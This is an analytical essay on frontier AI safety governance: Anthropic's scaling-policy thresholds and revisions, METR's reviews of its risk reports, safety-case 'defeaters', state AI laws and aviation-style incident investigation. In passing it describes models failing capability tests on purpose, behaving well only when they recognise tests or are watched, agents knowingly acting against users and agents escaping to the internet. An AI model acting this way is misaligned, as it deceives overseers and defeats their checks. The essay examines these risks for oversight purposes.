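The same speed-up can correctly be reported as twofold, threefold or ninefold, depending on what is measured. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out its thresholds, gives the example of a lab whose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for ninefold growth overall. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of growth into one, which is 81-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of improvement in one. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter about equally in finding such improvements. If so, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement without more computing power takes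 nine times as much labour. A lab could report the ninefold increase in labour to impress investors, or the twofold increase in overall pace to stay under a threshold.

A test also can't show how much more a model could do once the model answers nearly everything correctly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, says Anthropic's best tests of research ability had reached this point by August. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

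Staff then have to rely more on judgment. In February Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such decisions relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its risk report that month cited a survey of how its own staff used the model. When METR (2026) reviewed the report, it criticised the survey's sample size and the wording of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. The miscount may have been an honest mistake, but people tend not to look for mistakes that favour the answer they expect.

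When a result falls close to a threshold, the burden of proof matters a lot. In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, so an unclear result was a reason for caution. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic treats the threshold for automated research as crossed only if it determines that it has been, so an unclear result may change nothing. (OpenAI moved the other way after the Hugging Face attack, when it began requiring responders to find a reason to continue.) Anthropic still treated Opus 4.6 cautiously, publishing a report on the model's sabotage risks much as crossing the threshold would have required.

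Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees oversee the company's mission. The board and the trust have to approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that rival labs would create anyway. The chief executive, who must also persuade investors that Anthropic will grow, therefore usually has the last word on whether its models are safe enough.

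### Writing down the doubts

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer starts with the conclusion and looks for support, which invites the motivated reasoning that Kunda described. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, think developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. They propose searching for "defeaters", doubts that could undermine the argument, and dealing with each one.

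Suppose a lab argues that its model can't help with cyberattacks because it failed a set of hacking exercises. One defeater, or reason to doubt the argument, is that a more skilled user could have got better results from the model. Another is that the model failed on purpose. The lab has to answer each doubt with evidence, change the system or change the argument. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to be explicitly assigned to find flaws. They advise labs to prioritize doubts by how likely each is to hold up, how much it would damage the case and how much work it would take to resolve.

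They also calculated how confident a lab must be in each part of a safety case, using a fragment of a case about cyberattacks with seven parts that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole, a lab would need to be 99.3% confident in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If it were 95% confident in each part, it would be only 70% confident in the whole. Someone writing the case who wants to release the model could turn 70% into 95% by raising each estimate by about four points, and no single change would look dishonest. High confidence may be easier to reach when several different arguments support the same claim.

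Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses some of these methods. Its section on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, makes eight numbered claims and lists limitations. Four arguments support the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. These arguments may not be fully independent, because a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine several of them at once. Anthropic includes that possibility in its list of limitations. It also asked Claude to review the assessment, but Claude is not an outside reviewer, since Anthropic made it and the assessment concerns its own safety.

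In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Recording a doubt does little good unless the lab also records how much the doubt lowered its confidence.

### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. These are some of the main changes:

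| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | The old deadline favoured frequent tests over thorough ones | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Such AI could bring rapid, unpredictable advances | Stricter |
| February 2026 | No more promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever rivals do | Pausing alone could let the least careful labs set the pace | Looser |
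| April 2026 | The trust can demand outside review of risk reports | Not stated in the policy's log | Stricter |
| July 2026 | AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress doesn't count as "dramatic acceleration" | The threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement | Looser |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a risk report | It was already doing so | Stricter |

The most important change came in February, when Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It had previously committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. It fears that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

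Anthropic's case for building powerful AI depends on the belief that somebody else will build it anyway. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company calling its decision to build AI "a calculated bet" that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. To someone who accepts the bet, any rule that would make Anthropic fall behind seems to make the world more dangerous, so the mission to lead safely can become a reason to relax the rules that define what counts as safe.

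Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon build anything similar, or strong evidence that all rivals close to doing so have better protections. Labs keep most of their work on models and protections secret, so Anthropic may seldom have enough evidence to meet either condition.

The July change to the threshold is more technical. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools brought it back to that pace, Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold, because progress might continue steadily and never take off. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic adopted it on 8 July, one week before the assessment date in its August report. The change probably made no difference, because METR found that total progress had sped up.

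### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also revealed that its contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while filters against bioweapons were off, and it downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Publishing this shows that Anthropic does not hide everything embarrassing, but the report also shows that it reached the February verdict without noticing that an important protection was missing.

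The report was less frank about how much AI was speeding up research. The threshold required progress to double. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

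In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out most of the doubt. If Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2, for example, "not yet" would be the likelier answer, but readers looking for an early warning would still want to know about that chance. Motivated reasoning could explain the wording, but so could honest judgment, because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. We'd need to compare several reports to see whether its public statements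 are regularly more reassuring than its private ones.

### METR's November assessment

METR then studied the speed-up in much more detail. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

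METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's scores in the main analysis understated its earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

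People who work on AI risk might be inclined to find alarming results, so it matters that the evidence of accelerating AI R&D surprised them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Outsiders who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump, because much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic was using internally.

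METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which could reflect a concern for safety or a wish to protect its lead. Anthropic let METR publish an alarming conclusion, so it probably wasn't using the redactions to hide one. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says could mean several things.

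That same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two November statements about whether the threshold had been met can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

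Anthropic could legitimately rely on expectations, because the policy already allowed it to treat the threshold as crossed based on what it "observes or expects", and a warning is more useful before the event. But relying on expectations left open whether the August verdict had been wrong. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on the evidence METR published.

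The distinction could also affect whether Anthropic needs outside review. Its policy requires that review for any heavily redacted risk report covering a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. If the company has crossed it but none of its models has, it's unclear whether the requirement applies yet. Anthropic plans to respond to a crossing by tightening security, keeping and searching detailed logs of its AI development, and testing its models' alignment. It doesn't have to stop training or releasing the models concerned, as the 2024 policy would have required if a company crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards.

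### Flexible rules or better ones?

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments in February, and that some have concluded no lab's safety promises are worth anything. GovAI, a research organisation, views the policy change more favourably. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow, although it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

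Labs sometimes need to change their safety rules in response to new evidence. In 2023 Anthropic planned to keep a sixfold safety margin between its tests and a dangerous level of ability. It dropped the plan a year later because nobody could predict the margin reliably, and keeping it would have given a false sense of precision. It also admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, a minor delay.

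The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. In 2026, Anthropic mainly tightened its requirements for review and disclosure and loosened those for when it would have to act. If the company had only been responding to new knowledge, we might expect some of that knowledge to have strengthened its duty to act, especially in a year when AI research sped up so much. But its argument about rivals would also explain this pattern, since disclosure puts a careful lab at much less of a disadvantage than pausing alone.

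The disagreement therefore depends on whether a lab that paused alone would make the world less safe. OpenAI's two pauses were too short to settle that. Anthropic can make its case more credible by keeping the commitments it still has. It has promised to try not to weaken its public safety goals merely because it can't achieve them. One of those goals involves isolated computer networks, and Anthropic has already written that it doubts these will be feasible within one or two years.

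### Which checks have changed anything?

Thresholds fixed in advance can lead a lab to add real protections, but the lab can still weaken what they require. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. Eight days earlier, the company had narrowed the security standard for those protections so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that they added little to the risk.

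OpenAI's safety cases are too new to judge. The company described them in November 2026, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. If OpenAI delayed or changed a model because nobody could resolve a doubt about it, that would be good evidence that the safety cases work.

Outside review has the clearest record of finding mistakes. METR noticed the miscounted survey answer, and Anthropic then planned to correct its February report. METR may also have influenced the November decision, though Anthropic had already warned investors that it was close to the threshold.

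But METR works only with the access that labs give it. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Still, a reviewer that needs access to the next model has a reason to avoid offending the lab. It helps that Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and lets the trust approve the choice of reviewer. The trust could also have demanded an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it hadn't.

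Independent checking is rare in the wider field too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. This was a small pilot in which one person judged the papers, but it suggests that researchers admit doubts about their work much more readily than they let others investigate them.

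States have begun to require some checks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require these reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster says Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028.

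There is little evidence yet that these laws have changed a lab's decisions, and only California's is in force. A reporting deadline also wouldn't have helped OpenAI notice the signs it missed before July. If a lab writes its own framework, an auditor may check only whether the lab followed it, not whether it was strict enough.

California also protects whistleblowers, but mainly staff whose jobs involve assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who saw agents escaping might not qualify. Anthropic promises its staff anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and freedom to raise safety concerns publicly. We can't judge these protections by counting reports, because a small number could mean little is wrong or people are afraid to speak.

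### How aviation investigates accidents

After an air crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation. The board is independent of the agency that regulates airlines and has legal power to obtain evidence. The manufacturer's engineers help to establish the facts, but the board decides the probable cause and publishes its report without needing the manufacturer's consent.

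This made a difference after a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing all 132 people on board. Boeing argued that a pilot had probably pushed the rudder the wrong way. After more than four years, the board concluded that the rudder had most likely jammed and moved opposite to the pilot's command. Regulators later ordered a redesign. Boeing may have sincerely believed that the pilot was at fault, but that explanation would also have cost the company much less.

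METR wants AI incidents to be investigated in a similar way to air crashes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. For the worst incidents, it wants independent researchers to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI agreed to give it some of this access for the Hugging Face incident, but air crash investigators don't need Boeing's agreement.

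AI investigators would still have a harder job than aviation investigators. Navaie notes that commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but warns that AI has no comparable accident statistics and no stable list of ways to fail. AI models, unlike aircraft parts, may also behave better when they are being watched.

Aviation's system for reporting close calls may be easier to copy. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential service that lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report dangerous mistakes, and regulators generally don't penalise someone who promptly reports an unintentional one. An OpenAI employee who saw agents reach the internet in May could have used such a service to alert people outside their team, long before anyone knew an accident would follow.
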